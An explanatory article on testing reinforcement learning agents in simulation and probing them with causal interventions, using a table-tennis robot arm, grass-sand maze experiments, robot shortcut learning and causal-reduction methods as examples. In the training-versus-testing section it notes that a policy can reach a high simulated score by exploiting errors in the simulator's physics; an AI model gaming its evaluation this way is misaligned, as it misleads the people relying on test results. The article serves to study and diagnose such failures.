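# Testing reinforcement learning agents in simulation before real-world use, and the limits of probing them with interventions

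## What does it mean to test an agent in simulation first and to probe it with interventions?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what happens, and gradually changes to score higher. Engineers use RL to produce controllers for robots, vehicles and other machines. These controllers are usually neural networks, whose workings nobody can simply read off. Before using a controller on a real machine, engineers normally run it in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings would respond. Testers use these runs to measure how often the controller succeeds. To find out why it succeeds or fails, they can also probe it with interventions, which means deliberately changing something, such as a motor command or the position of an object, and measuring what follows.

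### The loop of observation, action and reward

The standard textbook account of reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, divides the world in two. The agent makes the decisions, and everything outside it is the environment. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The loop therefore leaves a trail of the form

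S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, …

A real machine rarely has access to the whole state. Its observations, such as camera images and sensor readings, contain part of the state and some noise. The agent's policy is the rule that turns these observations into actions.

Many tasks break up naturally into episodes, each a single run from a starting state to an end. The environment then resets to a standard start or to one drawn at random from a fixed range. Each episode begins independently of how the last one ended, so a tester can count it as a separate trial. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, though some versions give later rewards less weight. The goal of training is to find a policy whose average return is as high as possible.

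Sutton and Barto treat a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment, because they count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it. The agent's action is only the command. A tester who alters the command changes the action, while one who weakens the motor changes the environment, even if the arm moves the same way in both cases.

The running example from here on is a robot arm that returns table-tennis balls. Büchler, Guist and colleagues describe the real arm in *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots* (2020). It has four joints and eight artificial muscles, which contract when the air pressure inside them rises. Each muscle can pull but not push, so every joint has two muscles working against each other. A launcher fires balls at the arm, cameras track them, and the arm is meant to return each ball to a chosen point on the far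 side of the table. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues later trained a policy in a simulation based on this set-up and probed the policy there, in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025).

The state in this task consists of 22 numbers: four joint angles, four joint velocities, eight muscle pressures, and the position and velocity of the ball in three dimensions. The action consists of eight numbers, one for each muscle, which give the change in the pressure that the controller requests. On the real arm, the policy issues a new action every 10 milliseconds. Each ball is one episode. In the simulation, an episode typically lasts 90 to 100 steps if the racket hits the ball and 125 to 135 if it does not.

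The reward is zero at every step except the last. If the racket touched the ball, the simulation follows the ball until it lands and pays

R = max(1 − (d/3)^¾, −0.2),

where d is the distance between the landing point and the target. A perfect shot earns 1, and a wild one costs at most 0.2. If the racket missed, the reward is minus the smallest distance that ever separated racket and ball, so that a near miss scores better than a hopeless one. Since all the earlier rewards are zero, the return equals this final number. It grades the stroke as a whole and gives no hint as to which of the hundred or so actions before it made the difference.

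### What a simulator computes

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) defines a simulation as a computational approximation of the real world. Formally, a simulation approximates how the real state changes after a given action and what the sensors would read in a given state. Neither approximation is exact, and the differences between the simulator and the real system make up the sim-to-real gap.

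A physics simulator runs through a fixed sequence of calculations at each time step. *Simulation*, a documentation page for MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use, describes this sequence. The engine first uses the current positions to calculate where every body is and which bodies are touching, then uses the velocities to calculate effects such as damping. Next, the policy receives its observation and supplies an action as the control signal. The engine converts the action into forces, adds the forces that arise at contacts and joint limits, and calculates the resulting accelerations. Finally, it moves the whole system forward by one small step of time.

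These calculations are deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs give the same run. The tester can also read, store, copy or overwrite the full state, and apply an outside force to any body. Any randomness in an episode, such as a slightly different launch each time, comes from a random number generator whose starting value (the seed) the tester can fix.

Training in simulation and testing in simulation are separate activities, although one program often serves for both. During training, the learning algorithm uses the rewards from each batch of episodes to adjust the policy network's weights. During testing, the weights stay fixed and the reward only measures performance. Kekić and colleagues did both in simulation, training their table-tennis policy for 3 million steps and then studying the trained policy. Büchler and colleagues trained theirs on the physical arm. It matters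 whether the same simulator is used for training and testing because, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn, a policy can reach a high score in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulator's physics. A test in that same simulator will return the same high score because it contains the same errors.

### From simulation to release

Testing usually moves from simulation to a bench or hardware rig, then to supervised trials in real conditions, and finally to release. Each step costs more and puts more at risk than the last, so testers try to find every fault at the earliest stage where it can be detected.

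Simulation should catch obvious failures, such as a policy that swings the wrong way, hits the table or fails whenever the ball comes from the left. These failures damage nothing in a simulator. Testers can also try far more starting conditions than they could set up by hand.

A hardware rig uses the real machine, or part of it, and keeps the rest artificial. It should reveal what the simulator gets wrong about the hardware, such as friction, delays, sensor noise and actuators that behave differently when warm. Büchler and colleagues used a similar setup, although they built it for learning. They considered the available models of pneumatic muscles too poor to simulate the arm, so they used the real arm and made only the ball virtual. In each episode, a computer replayed one of 100 recorded ball flights and copied the real arm's measured position into the simulation at every step. After the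 virtual racket hit the virtual ball, the computer calculated the rest of the flight. The arm made more than 15,000 strokes this way without touching a real ball.

Supervised real trials then put the complete system among real objects, and sometimes real people, with someone present who can stop it. They should catch faults that arise only when everything acts together. The table-tennis arm was tested on 107 real balls from the launcher. It hit 96% of them and returned about three quarters to the other side (the paper gives both 77% and 75%). Real trials can also be done in stages. *Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Table Tennis* (2020), which used a different robot, first measured how much noise the learning process would face on the real system, then set the robot against a human player in four exercises of increasing difficulty. In the simplest, the human played the same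 serve every time.

Testing continues after release, through monitoring, to catch situations too rare to appear in any trial of reasonable length and problems that develop as machines wear.

Regulators of automated driving list much the same kinds of evidence. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a document from the French transport ministry, describes a United Nations approach that combines audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. A test track resembles a hardware rig in that the vehicle is real and the surroundings are staged. The proposed UN regulation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) calls for manufacturers to carry out virtual, track and real-world tests, document an argument that the system is safe, and monitor vehicles once they are on the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that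 the responsible UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The list does not set an order for the tests, though the obvious one is to start with those that are cheap and harmless and move on to those that are expensive and risky.

### Causes and interventions

A record of episodes shows which things tend to occur together, whereas probing is meant to show what would happen if one of those things were different. Distinguishing the two requires a suitable notation, usually the structural causal model. This is a list of equations, one per variable, each stating how its direct causes and chance determine that variable.

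A small model of the table-tennis task needs three variables. Let B record whether the ball flies wide, A whether the policy orders a sharp rise in pressure in one particular muscle, and Y whether the ball comes back over the net:

B := f₁(U₁)

A := f₂(B, U₂)

Y := f₃(A, B, U₃)

The U terms stand for chance. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the equations run in only one direction. A wide ball can cause a pressure rise, but forcing a pressure rise does not make the ball fly wide.

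An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others alone. The expression do(A = 1) replaces the second line with A := 1, so the muscle gets its sharp rise in every episode, whatever the ball does. P(Y | A = 1) is the probability of a return among the episodes in which the policy itself produced the rise, so it covers only the kinds of ball that led the policy to do that. P(Y | do(A = 1)) is the probability of a return when the tester imposes the rise on every episode, whether the ball is wide or easy.

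Observing and intervening can give very different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of all balls fly wide, and that the policy raises the muscle's pressure for 80% of wide balls and 20% of the others. Suppose also that the arm returns 40% of wide balls and 90% of the others, whether or not the pressure rises. In episodes where the pressure rises, 80% of balls are wide, so the arm returns 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%. In episodes where it doesn't, the arm returns 80%. A tester who only watched would suspect that the muscle was causing the misses. But if the tester raises the pressure in every episode, half the balls are still wide and the arm returns 65%, the same as when the tester prevents the pressure from rising in any episode. Raising the pressure therefore has no effect on the return rate. The flight of the ball is a confounder, a common cause that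 makes pressure and failure vary together although neither causes the other.

Replacing an equation is often too drastic for a moving robot, since an arm with one muscle held at a fixed setting can hardly play table tennis. A shift intervention is gentler because it keeps the equation and adds a chosen amount i, as in A := f₂(B, U₂) + i, where A now stands for the size of the pressure change. The policy still responds to the ball, but the muscle receives a slightly larger or smaller pressure change than the policy set. For the result to be evidence about causes, the tester has to choose i without regard to the ball, for example at random.

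A whole episode is also a structural causal model, just a longer one. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a technical report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes the interaction between agent and environment with four equations that repeat at every step. The new state of the world depends on the old state and the last action, the observation depends on the state of the world, the agent's memory depends on its previous memory and the observation, and the action depends on the memory. All the randomness comes from one random seed. When the agent and environment are both programs, these equations are lines of code, and an experimenter intervenes by overwriting the value that one of them produces.

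Interventions fall into four kinds, depending on which value the tester overwrites. The first changes the agent's actions, as when Kekić and colleagues added a small random amount to each pressure command before the simulated arm carried it out. The second changes the starting conditions. Déletang and colleagues, who worked with agents in simple grid-like worlds, moved a reward to another part of a room before the agent set off. The third changes the surroundings or the agent's own state during an episode. In another experiment, they pushed an agent across a corridor halfway through its route. The fourth changes the policy's internals. The simulated table-tennis policy uses a network with one hidden layer of 380 units, and a tester could set one unit to zero and see whether the stroke changes.

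This reference covers interventions on actions, on starting conditions, and on the surroundings or the agent's state during an episode. None of them requires access to the network's internals, so testers can use them on any policy they can run.

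## What does intervening on an agent show that watching it cannot?

If two features of a task always occur together, a tester cannot tell from recorded episodes which of them a policy responds to. The tester has to separate the features and see which one the behaviour follows. In March 2021, Déletang and colleagues described a general procedure for doing this with artificial agents and applied it to six small examples, each posing a question that observation alone cannot answer. The examples used toy mazes and the report is more than five years old, but later work on diagnosing agents has followed much the same steps.

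### The procedure

The procedure has three components: the agent and its environment, a simulator that runs them, and a causal reasoning engine, which is a program that uses structural causal models to compute answers to the analyst's questions.

The analyst first runs episodes and looks for behaviour that suggests a hypothesis, such as "this agent turns left whenever it stands on sand". The analyst then picks a few variables that capture the hypothesis, states a causal model of which variables directly affect which, and estimates the model's probabilities from about 1,000 rollouts. The engine can now calculate the answer to a query such as P(Y | do(X = x)). Finally, the analyst makes the change in the simulator and compares the result with the calculation. This check is important because the calculation assumes the causal model is correct. If the analyst has left out a direct effect, the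 engine will still return a number, and only the experiment can show that the number is wrong.

### The grass-sand maze

In the best-known example, an agent enters a forked maze with a floor of grass or sand and a reward at either the left or the right end. Normally one hidden choice of maze determines both the floor and the side of the reward, so one floor type goes with rewards on the left and the other with rewards on the right. Let R be the side of the reward, F the floor and T the side where the agent ends up.

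Two trained agents, A and B, each go left about 99.6% of the time when the reward is on the left, so P(T = left | R = left) = 0.996 for both. An agent could get this score by looking for the reward or by looking at the floor.

To tell these apart, the analyst asks for P(T = left | do(R = left)), the probability that the agent goes left when someone places the reward on the left regardless of the floor. The intervention cuts the link between the hidden choice of maze and the reward. It does not affect how often each floor occurs, P(F = f), or how the agent behaves on a given floor with the reward on a given side, P(T = left | R = left, F = f). Averaging the agent's behaviour over the floors gives the adjustment formula:

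P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | R = left, F = f) × P(F = f)

The ordinary conditional probability has the same form but uses the weights P(F = f | R = left). Almost all of the weight falls on the floor that normally accompanies a left-hand reward, so the result barely reflects what the agent does on the other floor.

Agent B goes to the reward on both floors, so its average stays at 0.996. Agent A has learned to follow the floor and almost entirely ignores the reward. It nearly always goes left on the floor it associates with left and almost never on the other, so it would go left in about 50% of episodes if the two floors occurred equally often. The reported figure is 0.536, which fits if the floor associated with left made up about 53% of the episodes.

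The formula also shows when watching would have been enough. Its right-hand side contains only ordinary probabilities, which an observer could estimate from records that include the floor and contain every combination of floor and reward position. More generally, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the do-calculus, a set of rules, can determine for any given causal diagram whether the available data are enough to work out the effect of an intervention. In the maze, the problem is a missing combination. If the reward is never on the left when the floor is of the other type, no number of ordinary episodes will show what agent A does in that case, so someone has to build a maze with that combination to find out.

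In another of the six examples, two agents always move the same way because one leads and the other imitates it. Watching them cannot show, even in principle, which one leads. If their moves are X and Y, the joint probability P(X, Y) can be written as P(X) × P(Y | X), with X leading, or as P(Y) × P(X | Y), with Y leading. Both models fit any record of the moves equally well. If the analyst forces one agent to turn left, however, the other will follow only if it is the imitator.

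### The same fault in real robots

Real robots make agent A's mistake too. The clearest evidence comes from policies trained to imitate demonstrations. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) controlled a robot arm with π0, a policy already trained on large collections of robot data. They trained it further on two sets of demonstrations, each pairing one camera viewpoint with one instruction. When they gave it the instruction from one set and the viewpoint from the other, it often carried out the task paired with that viewpoint, and it succeeded only 20% of the time.

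Xing and colleagues also worked out how strongly such data tie the viewpoint to the task. Suppose that two sets of demonstrations share no viewpoints and no tasks, and that viewpoint and task vary independently within each set. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), is then

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two sets, measured in bits. With a single viewpoint and a single task in each set, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With two equally common viewpoints and two equally common tasks in each, C is 4 and the value falls to 0.5.

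Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success on the swapped pairs from 20% to 75%, while adding artificially generated views from the other camera raised it to 55%. But in a simulated experiment with a different policy, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 while giving each task its own viewpoint reduced success on new combinations to zero. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise notes that more data help only if they add the relevant variation.

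A bookshelf task in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows the same problem with a different cue. A real robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls mostly occurred in front of a white background. When tested against white, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, causing that book to fall. It succeeded 44% of the time. After the researchers identified the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%. This also supports the diagnosis, since weakening the correlation in the training data removed much of the fault.

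### Memory, weak spots and causal pathways

Interventions can also show where an agent keeps information. In another example by Déletang and colleagues, the floor at the start of a corridor indicates which way to turn at the far end. An agent that turns correctly could have stored this cue in its internal memory. It could also have stored it in its position, by walking along one wall after seeing grass and the other after seeing sand, then turning according to which wall it is next to. The analysts tested this by pushing the agent to the opposite side of the corridor halfway along. When the agent stored the cue in its position, the rate of correct turns after the push was 0.107, compared with 0.996 when nothing had disturbed the stored cue. This would matter for a real machine, because a bump or a gust of wind could erase a memory stored in its position.

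Later work suggests that agents pick up this habit easily. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, proved that when an observation guarantees that some earlier observation occurred, an agent needs less information to represent its history. They then trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. Nobody had trained the agents to use the path as memory. But the path also shows an agent where to go, so this comparison partly measures the benefit of guidance as well as memory.

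Moving the reward around a room tests how well an agent generalises. If the reward seldom appears in one part of the room, an agent can often fail there and still have a high average score. Suppose one reward in twenty appears in that part, and the agent succeeds 23% of the time there and 99% of the time elsewhere. Its average would be 95%. Déletang and colleagues therefore placed the reward in each quadrant on purpose. Their agent B scored only 0.230 when the reward was in the north.

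The last example separates the direct and indirect effects of one variable on another. A door that may be open or closed stands between the agent and a reward, and a key opens it. The state of the door affects success directly, because a closed door blocks the way. It can also affect success indirectly, by changing whether the agent fetches the key. The indirect effect is how much the state of the door changes the chance that the agent takes the key, multiplied by how much having the key changes the chance of a reward.

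Both agents can be seen opening closed doors with keys, but the interventions showed that only agent A fetches the key because the door is closed. Agent A obtained the reward with probability 0.979 when the analysts made sure that it had the key and 0.497 when they made sure that it did not, a difference of 0.482. The indirect effect was 0.234. Dividing this by 0.482 shows that a closed door made agent A about 49 percentage points more likely to take the key. Having the key made an even larger difference for agent B, 0.993 against 0.334, but the indirect effect was just 0.001, so agent B's decision to take the key hardly depended on the door.

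### Questions about a single episode

All these probabilities describe what happens over many episodes. After an accident, people usually want to know whether the agent would have done better in that particular episode if one thing had been different, which is a counterfactual question. To answer it with a structural causal model, the analyst infers the chance terms U from the record of the episode, replaces the equation for the thing being changed, and recalculates the outcome with the same U. A simulator makes this easy, because the tester can replay the episode with the same random seed and a single change.

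The result of an intervention may apply only to the episode in which it was made. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) includes a simulated physics puzzle in which the experimenter saves the state partway through and continues from there in several altered versions. In one episode, removing a deflector caused a failure but shrinking the ball did not. In another episode of the same puzzle, solved with a different strategy, the effects were reversed, so an average over the two would not have described either episode.

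Déletang and colleagues also considered what an analyst can do without a simulator. In their example, one of two gates is open at random, and the agent goes through and picks up a red or a green reward. Suppose the agent goes through the right gate and takes the red reward, and the analyst wants to know whether it would still have taken red if the left gate had been open instead. An analyst with a simulator can open the left gate and see what the agent does. Without one, the analyst has to infer the answer from prior knowledge of similar agents, for example that agents of this kind always prefer the same colour, and cannot check it because the episode cannot be run again.

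More data would not necessarily help. Suppose a table-tennis robot has two strokes, and each returns half of all balls. Some hidden property of the ball might make both strokes miss the same balls, or it might make each stroke miss exactly the balls the other returns. Since the robot can try only one stroke per ball, every experiment would show a 50% return rate in either case. But after a miss, the other stroke would certainly have failed in the first case and certainly have worked in the second.

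Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, show how wide this uncertainty can be. In a system with three states, they observe a move from state 0 to state 1 and ask where the system would have gone had it been in state 1 at that moment. The ordinary probabilities are known exactly: from state 1 it goes to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. But the counterfactual probability of each move can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which of the compatible causal models is true. The widely used Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65. Lally and colleagues add two assumptions about how counterfactual outcomes may differ from observed ones. One is that an outcome that could have occurred but did not should never become more likely in the counterfactual case. These assumptions alone narrow the ranges to exactly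 0.4 and 0.6. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the bounds to systems whose ordinary probabilities are themselves uncertain, as they would be for almost any real machine.

A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 led to a public dispute of this kind. A driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a parked or waiting vehicle. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo reported that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. When the company modelled the same scene with a fully attentive human driver, the impact came at about 14 mph. This comparison replaces the driver but keeps the situation, including the car's approach speed.

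Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, questions whether that is the right comparison in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* He argues that a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risks of the setting, which included a nearby school at drop-off time, other children and a crossing guard, and might have been going more slowly before the child appeared. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US accident investigator, places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond a 15 mph zone, beside a queue of five vehicles. Waymo's figure could be correct without settling Koopman's question, because the two counterfactuals change different things.

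### Automating the method

Déletang and colleagues list several limits of their method. It takes a lot of manual work, it depends on the analyst thinking of good hypotheses (which simulation does not change), and they give no confidence intervals. Intervals would be needed to judge smaller effects, but their absence matters little for the main results because chance cannot explain a gap between 0.536 and 0.996. With 1,000 independent episodes, a proportion of 0.536 has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and with 250 it would be about 6.

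Researchers tried to reduce this labour almost immediately. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) describes an algorithm that automatically questions an agent, by setting up states and plans, to learn when each of its actions is possible and what the action does. Most recent work concerns language-model agents, in which a large language model carries out a task by calling software tools, browsing websites or editing files. Their episodes are mostly text, so it is fairly simple to change a step and rerun the rest.

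In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 failed runs using only the logs and found that the decisive error marked by human annotators was uncertain in 14 of them, often because the agents had tried several approaches that each went wrong in a different place. Their system has a language model propose where a run failed, edits the plan or instruction at that point, and reruns the task from there. This confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the proposed explanations, depending on the set of tasks, and left the rest undecided. It turned 18–28% of the failures into successes on the two main sets of tasks. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each fix the same run, so a successful repair does not prove that the error was the only cause.

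*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) adds confidence intervals. The method has the agent redo one decision, continues the run from there many times, and measures how often the outcome changes. Redoing an early decision also means redoing all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. When two steps cause a failure only in combination, a separate calculation divides the responsibility between them. In an artificial test case, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, which is close to an equal split. The evidence so far comes from cases like this one, where the correct cause was built in.

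An explanation that fits one failure may not describe a general fault. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, test this by building three or more new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format. If the same error recurs in at least two thirds of these tasks, they attribute it to the agent. If it never recurs, they attribute it to the original task. They ran the system on 22 combinations of model and supporting software and collected 1,244 failures. Human reviewers accepted 90% of the descriptions the system assigned. But all the new tasks contain the suspected trigger, so recurrence shows that the error is general without showing that the trigger causes it. To show the cause, the error would also have to disappear when the trigger is removed, as in the grass-sand maze, where agent A's success depended on the floor.

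*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of interventions without replaying runs. Each time an agent proposes a certain kind of action, such as changing a customer's order, a virtual coin toss decides whether a reviewer checks it first. Comparing the final outcomes of checked and unchecked actions in similar situations gives the average effect of a check at that point. The effects varied considerably between actions, and some checks could make the result worse. This approach needs no access to the agent's internals and no way to restore an earlier state, but it gives only averages over groups of decisions, so it cannot determine what would have happened in a particular run.

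*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) avoids interventions by constructing causal diagrams of RL agents from recorded episodes, which is faster than running experiments. This assumes that the recorded variables include every relevant common cause. In the grass-sand maze, a record that omitted the floor would violate that assumption. Even if the floor were recorded, the record would still lack the combinations that distinguish agent A from agent B. Kekić and colleagues do intervene, but they rely less on the analyst's guesses. They make many random changes to an agent's actions and use an algorithm to find the pattern that best explains success and failure.

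## How can random changes to an agent's actions explain why it fails?

In each maze experiment, the analyst already suspected a cause, for example that the agent was following the floor. With a robot arm, there is no such short list of possible causes to test. In the simulated table-tennis task, the states and actions of one episode come to roughly 3,000 numbers, with a single return at the end. To find the pattern in these numbers that determines the return, Kekić and colleagues add small random amounts to the policy's actions and fit a causal model with two variables, in which a summary cause Z drives the return Y. They call the method nonlinear targeted causal reduction, "targeted" because it explains one chosen outcome and "reduction" because it replaces thousands of variables with two. They published it in July 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2026.

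### From shifts to a summary cause

The tester first draws a sequence of shifts d₀, d₁, d₂, …, one for each action, from a normal distribution centred on zero. At each step t of an episode, the policy selects an action Aₜ, but the simulator carries out Aₜ + dₜ. The policy observes the resulting state and reacts to it, so its later actions may also change. The tester repeats the same sequence in many episodes with new chance events, to see how the return varies under those shifts, and then draws a new sequence. Because the shifts are random, the ball cannot confound the relationship between them and the return.

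*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023), which describes an earlier, linear version of the method, gives a further reason for using shifts instead of fixed values. If a tester fixed a muscle's pressure command at step 50, an earlier change could no longer affect the stroke through that command. With hundreds of simultaneous interventions, many would block the effects of others. A shift only adds to the command, so earlier changes can still affect the stroke through it.

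A toy case with two actions shows what the algorithm has to learn. Suppose that

Y = 2A₀ − A₁ + noise.

The summary cause is then Z = 2A₀ − A₁. The rule that turns the states and actions of an episode into Z is a map that Kekić and colleagues write as τ (tau). A second map, ω (omega), turns the shifts into a change in Z. Here it is

ω(d₀, d₁) = 2d₀ − d₁.

Shifts of 0.1 and 0.3 change Z by 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the return should fall by 0.1 on average.

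The two maps have the same coefficients only because the second action ignores the first. Suppose the policy sets A₁ equal to A₀ plus some noise. Adding d₀ to the first action then raises the second by d₀ as well. The formula for Z stays the same, but ω becomes 2d₀ − (d₀ + d₁) = d₀ − d₁, and the same shifts lower the return by 0.2. So τ describes which values within an episode go with a high return, while ω describes the effect of shifting each action, including any changes the shift causes in later actions. The two differ most in a chain where each variable drives the next and the last one drives the target. In such a chain, τ gives all its weight to the last variable before the target, because every influence passes through it, while ω gives weight to every link.

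### Making the two levels agree

On a real task nobody knows the formula for Y, so the algorithm has to find τ and ω from the episodes. It compares two ways of predicting the effect of a sequence of shifts. The first runs the simulator with the shifts and uses τ to calculate Z from each episode. The second uses ω to calculate how far the shifts should move Z, then predicts the return with the two-variable model. If both give the same distribution of Z and Y for every sequence of shifts, the small model has interventional consistency with the large one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) states the same condition for causal abstractions in general, which are simple causal models that stand in for detailed ones.

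Perfect agreement is seldom possible with a complicated simulator, so the algorithm makes the disagreement as small as it can. It measures this with the consistency loss,

L_cons = average over shift sequences i of D( P_sim⁽ⁱ⁾(Y, Z) ‖ P_model^(ω(i))(Y, Z) ).

P_sim is the distribution from running the simulator and applying τ, and P_model is the distribution the two-variable model predicts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero only when they are identical. To make D easy to calculate, the algorithm treats the simulator's distribution as normal, with the same means, variances and covariance.

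For a single variable with standard deviation σ in both distributions, D is the squared difference between the means divided by 2σ². One wrong explanation of the first toy case, Z = 2A₀ and ω = 2d₀, ignores the second action. Under this explanation, shifts of 0.1 and 0.3 should raise the return by 0.2, but they lower it by 0.1. The correct maps don't have this mismatch of 0.3, which alone adds 0.3² / 2 = 0.045 to the disagreement for that sequence if σ is 1.

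The loss also penalises explanations that confuse a symptom with a cause. In 2023, Kekić and colleagues proved that the loss splits into two parts. One measures whether Z moves as ω predicts, and the other measures whether Z and Y keep the relationship they have in undisturbed episodes. The muscle pressure that rises mostly on wide balls is a symptom, because it predicts failure in undisturbed episodes but does not cause it. When random shifts change this pressure, the returns do not change with it, so the relationship weakens and the loss rises.

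They tested the linear version on physical systems where the right answer is known. In one, a ball rolls with friction through a landscape with two valleys, and the target is the valley where it comes to rest. The learned map emphasises the ball's position and velocity around the moment when it either crosses the hump or rolls back, which is when a push makes a difference. It does not emphasise the position just before the end, although that would predict the final valley almost perfectly. In another system, springs join four unequal masses, and the target is the speed of their centre of mass. The learned weights were proportional to the masses, as mechanics requires.

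### Reading the result as a heat map

A linear τ gives each feature at each step a single weight, so it can only represent features for which higher values are always better or always worse. It cannot represent a joint angle that is best in the middle of its range. In the nonlinear version, τ and ω can be curved. The small model stays linear, with Y = αZ + β + noise for some constants α and β, so a higher Z always pushes the return in the same direction.

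Curved maps are easier to fit, so they are also easier to overfit. The consistency loss compares only means, variances and covariances, so a flexible τ can achieve a low loss with a Z whose distribution has several separate peaks. Kekić and colleagues add a normality term to discourage this. The term rescales Z to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then measures the average gap between the cumulative distribution of the rescaled Z and that of a standard normal. The algorithm minimises the consistency loss plus a chosen multiple of this gap. In tests on small artificial models, the term greatly improved the match with the true answer when the shifts were weak compared with the natural noise, and made little difference otherwise.

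To make τ readable, they build it from fixed bell-shaped curves known as Gaussian kernels:

τ(X) = Σⱼ Σₜ Σₖ wⱼₜₖ × exp( −(xⱼₜ − μⱼₖ)² / 2σⱼ² ).

Here xⱼₜ is the value of feature j at step t. The kernel centres μⱼₖ are spread evenly over the feature's range, and σⱼ sets the kernels' width. The algorithm learns only the weights w. Each weight determines how much a feature adds to or subtracts from Z when it is near a given value at a given step. The analyst can plot one heat map per feature, with time along the bottom, the feature's value up the side and the contribution to Z as colour. The pendulum maps use 128 kernels for each feature at each step, and the table-tennis maps use 32 because of limited memory.

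In this form, the contributions only add up. A map can show that a high racket is good on average and that a high ball is difficult, but not that a high racket is good only for a high ball, because that would need a term involving both. This is a serious restriction when the task is to bring a racket to wherever the ball is.

### When is there only one explanation?

An explanation is of little use if a quite different one would fit the same episodes equally well. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact explanation is unique, apart from the choice of scale and zero point for Z, if several conditions hold:

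- Each state and action equals some function of the others plus noise plus its shift, and the rewards do not feed back into the states and actions.
- The noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards, and has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. Normal noise meets this condition, and uniform noise does not.
- Z has some effect on Y.
- The explanation is exact for every possible combination of shifts.

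The proof compares two versions of τ that both fit, meaning that they give the same average Z for every combination of shifts. Their difference, averaged over the noise, is therefore zero everywhere. The Fourier condition ensures that a nonzero difference could not average to zero everywhere, so the two versions must be the same.

This result does not guarantee that an exact explanation exists, but the paper describes a narrower class of models in which one does. In these models, all the noise is normally distributed and the shifts have a linear effect on the target. As in the toy case, ω is a weighted sum of the shifts, although τ may be nonlinear. The paper tests the algorithm on ten randomly generated models of this class, each with nine causes and one target. The algorithm brought the consistency loss close to zero and found maps that matched the known solutions. This is good evidence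 that the training procedure works when the assumptions hold. Because the models were built to satisfy those assumptions, the test does not show how often robots satisfy them.

The control tasks fail to meet at least one important condition of the theorem, which requires shifts to every variable that Z summarises, including the states. The tasks shift only the actions. For the linear version, Kekić and colleagues had already found in 2023 that uniqueness is lost when some of the summarised variables are not shifted.

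The range of the shifts also matters. Kekić and colleagues conjecture, with an argument but no proof, that if the shifts leave part of their possible range untried and one explanation brings the consistency loss to zero, then infinitely many others do too. In that case, two explanations have to agree, after blurring, only for the shifts that the tester has tried. They can differ in any number of ways elsewhere, and a loss that checks only means and variances rules out few of them. Under the assumptions of the linear version, however, a tester who shifts N variables needs only the undisturbed case and N sufficiently different combinations of shifts.

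Shifts drawn from a normal distribution can in principle take any value, but a tester can try only a finite number of them. If the tester shifts eight pressures at each of 100 steps, each sequence of shifts is a point in an 800-dimensional space, and even the 100,000 sequences used for table tennis cover it very thinly. The normality term and the kernels reduce the number of explanations the algorithm can choose from, but there is no proof that they leave only one. A conclusion drawn from a heat map therefore needs a separate check.

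### How large should the shifts be?

If the shifts are too small, the natural variation between episodes hides their effects. For example, if returns have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.1, which is as large as the whole effect in the first toy case. If the shifts are too large, the arm flails, and the tester learns about the flailing instead of the policy they wanted to understand.

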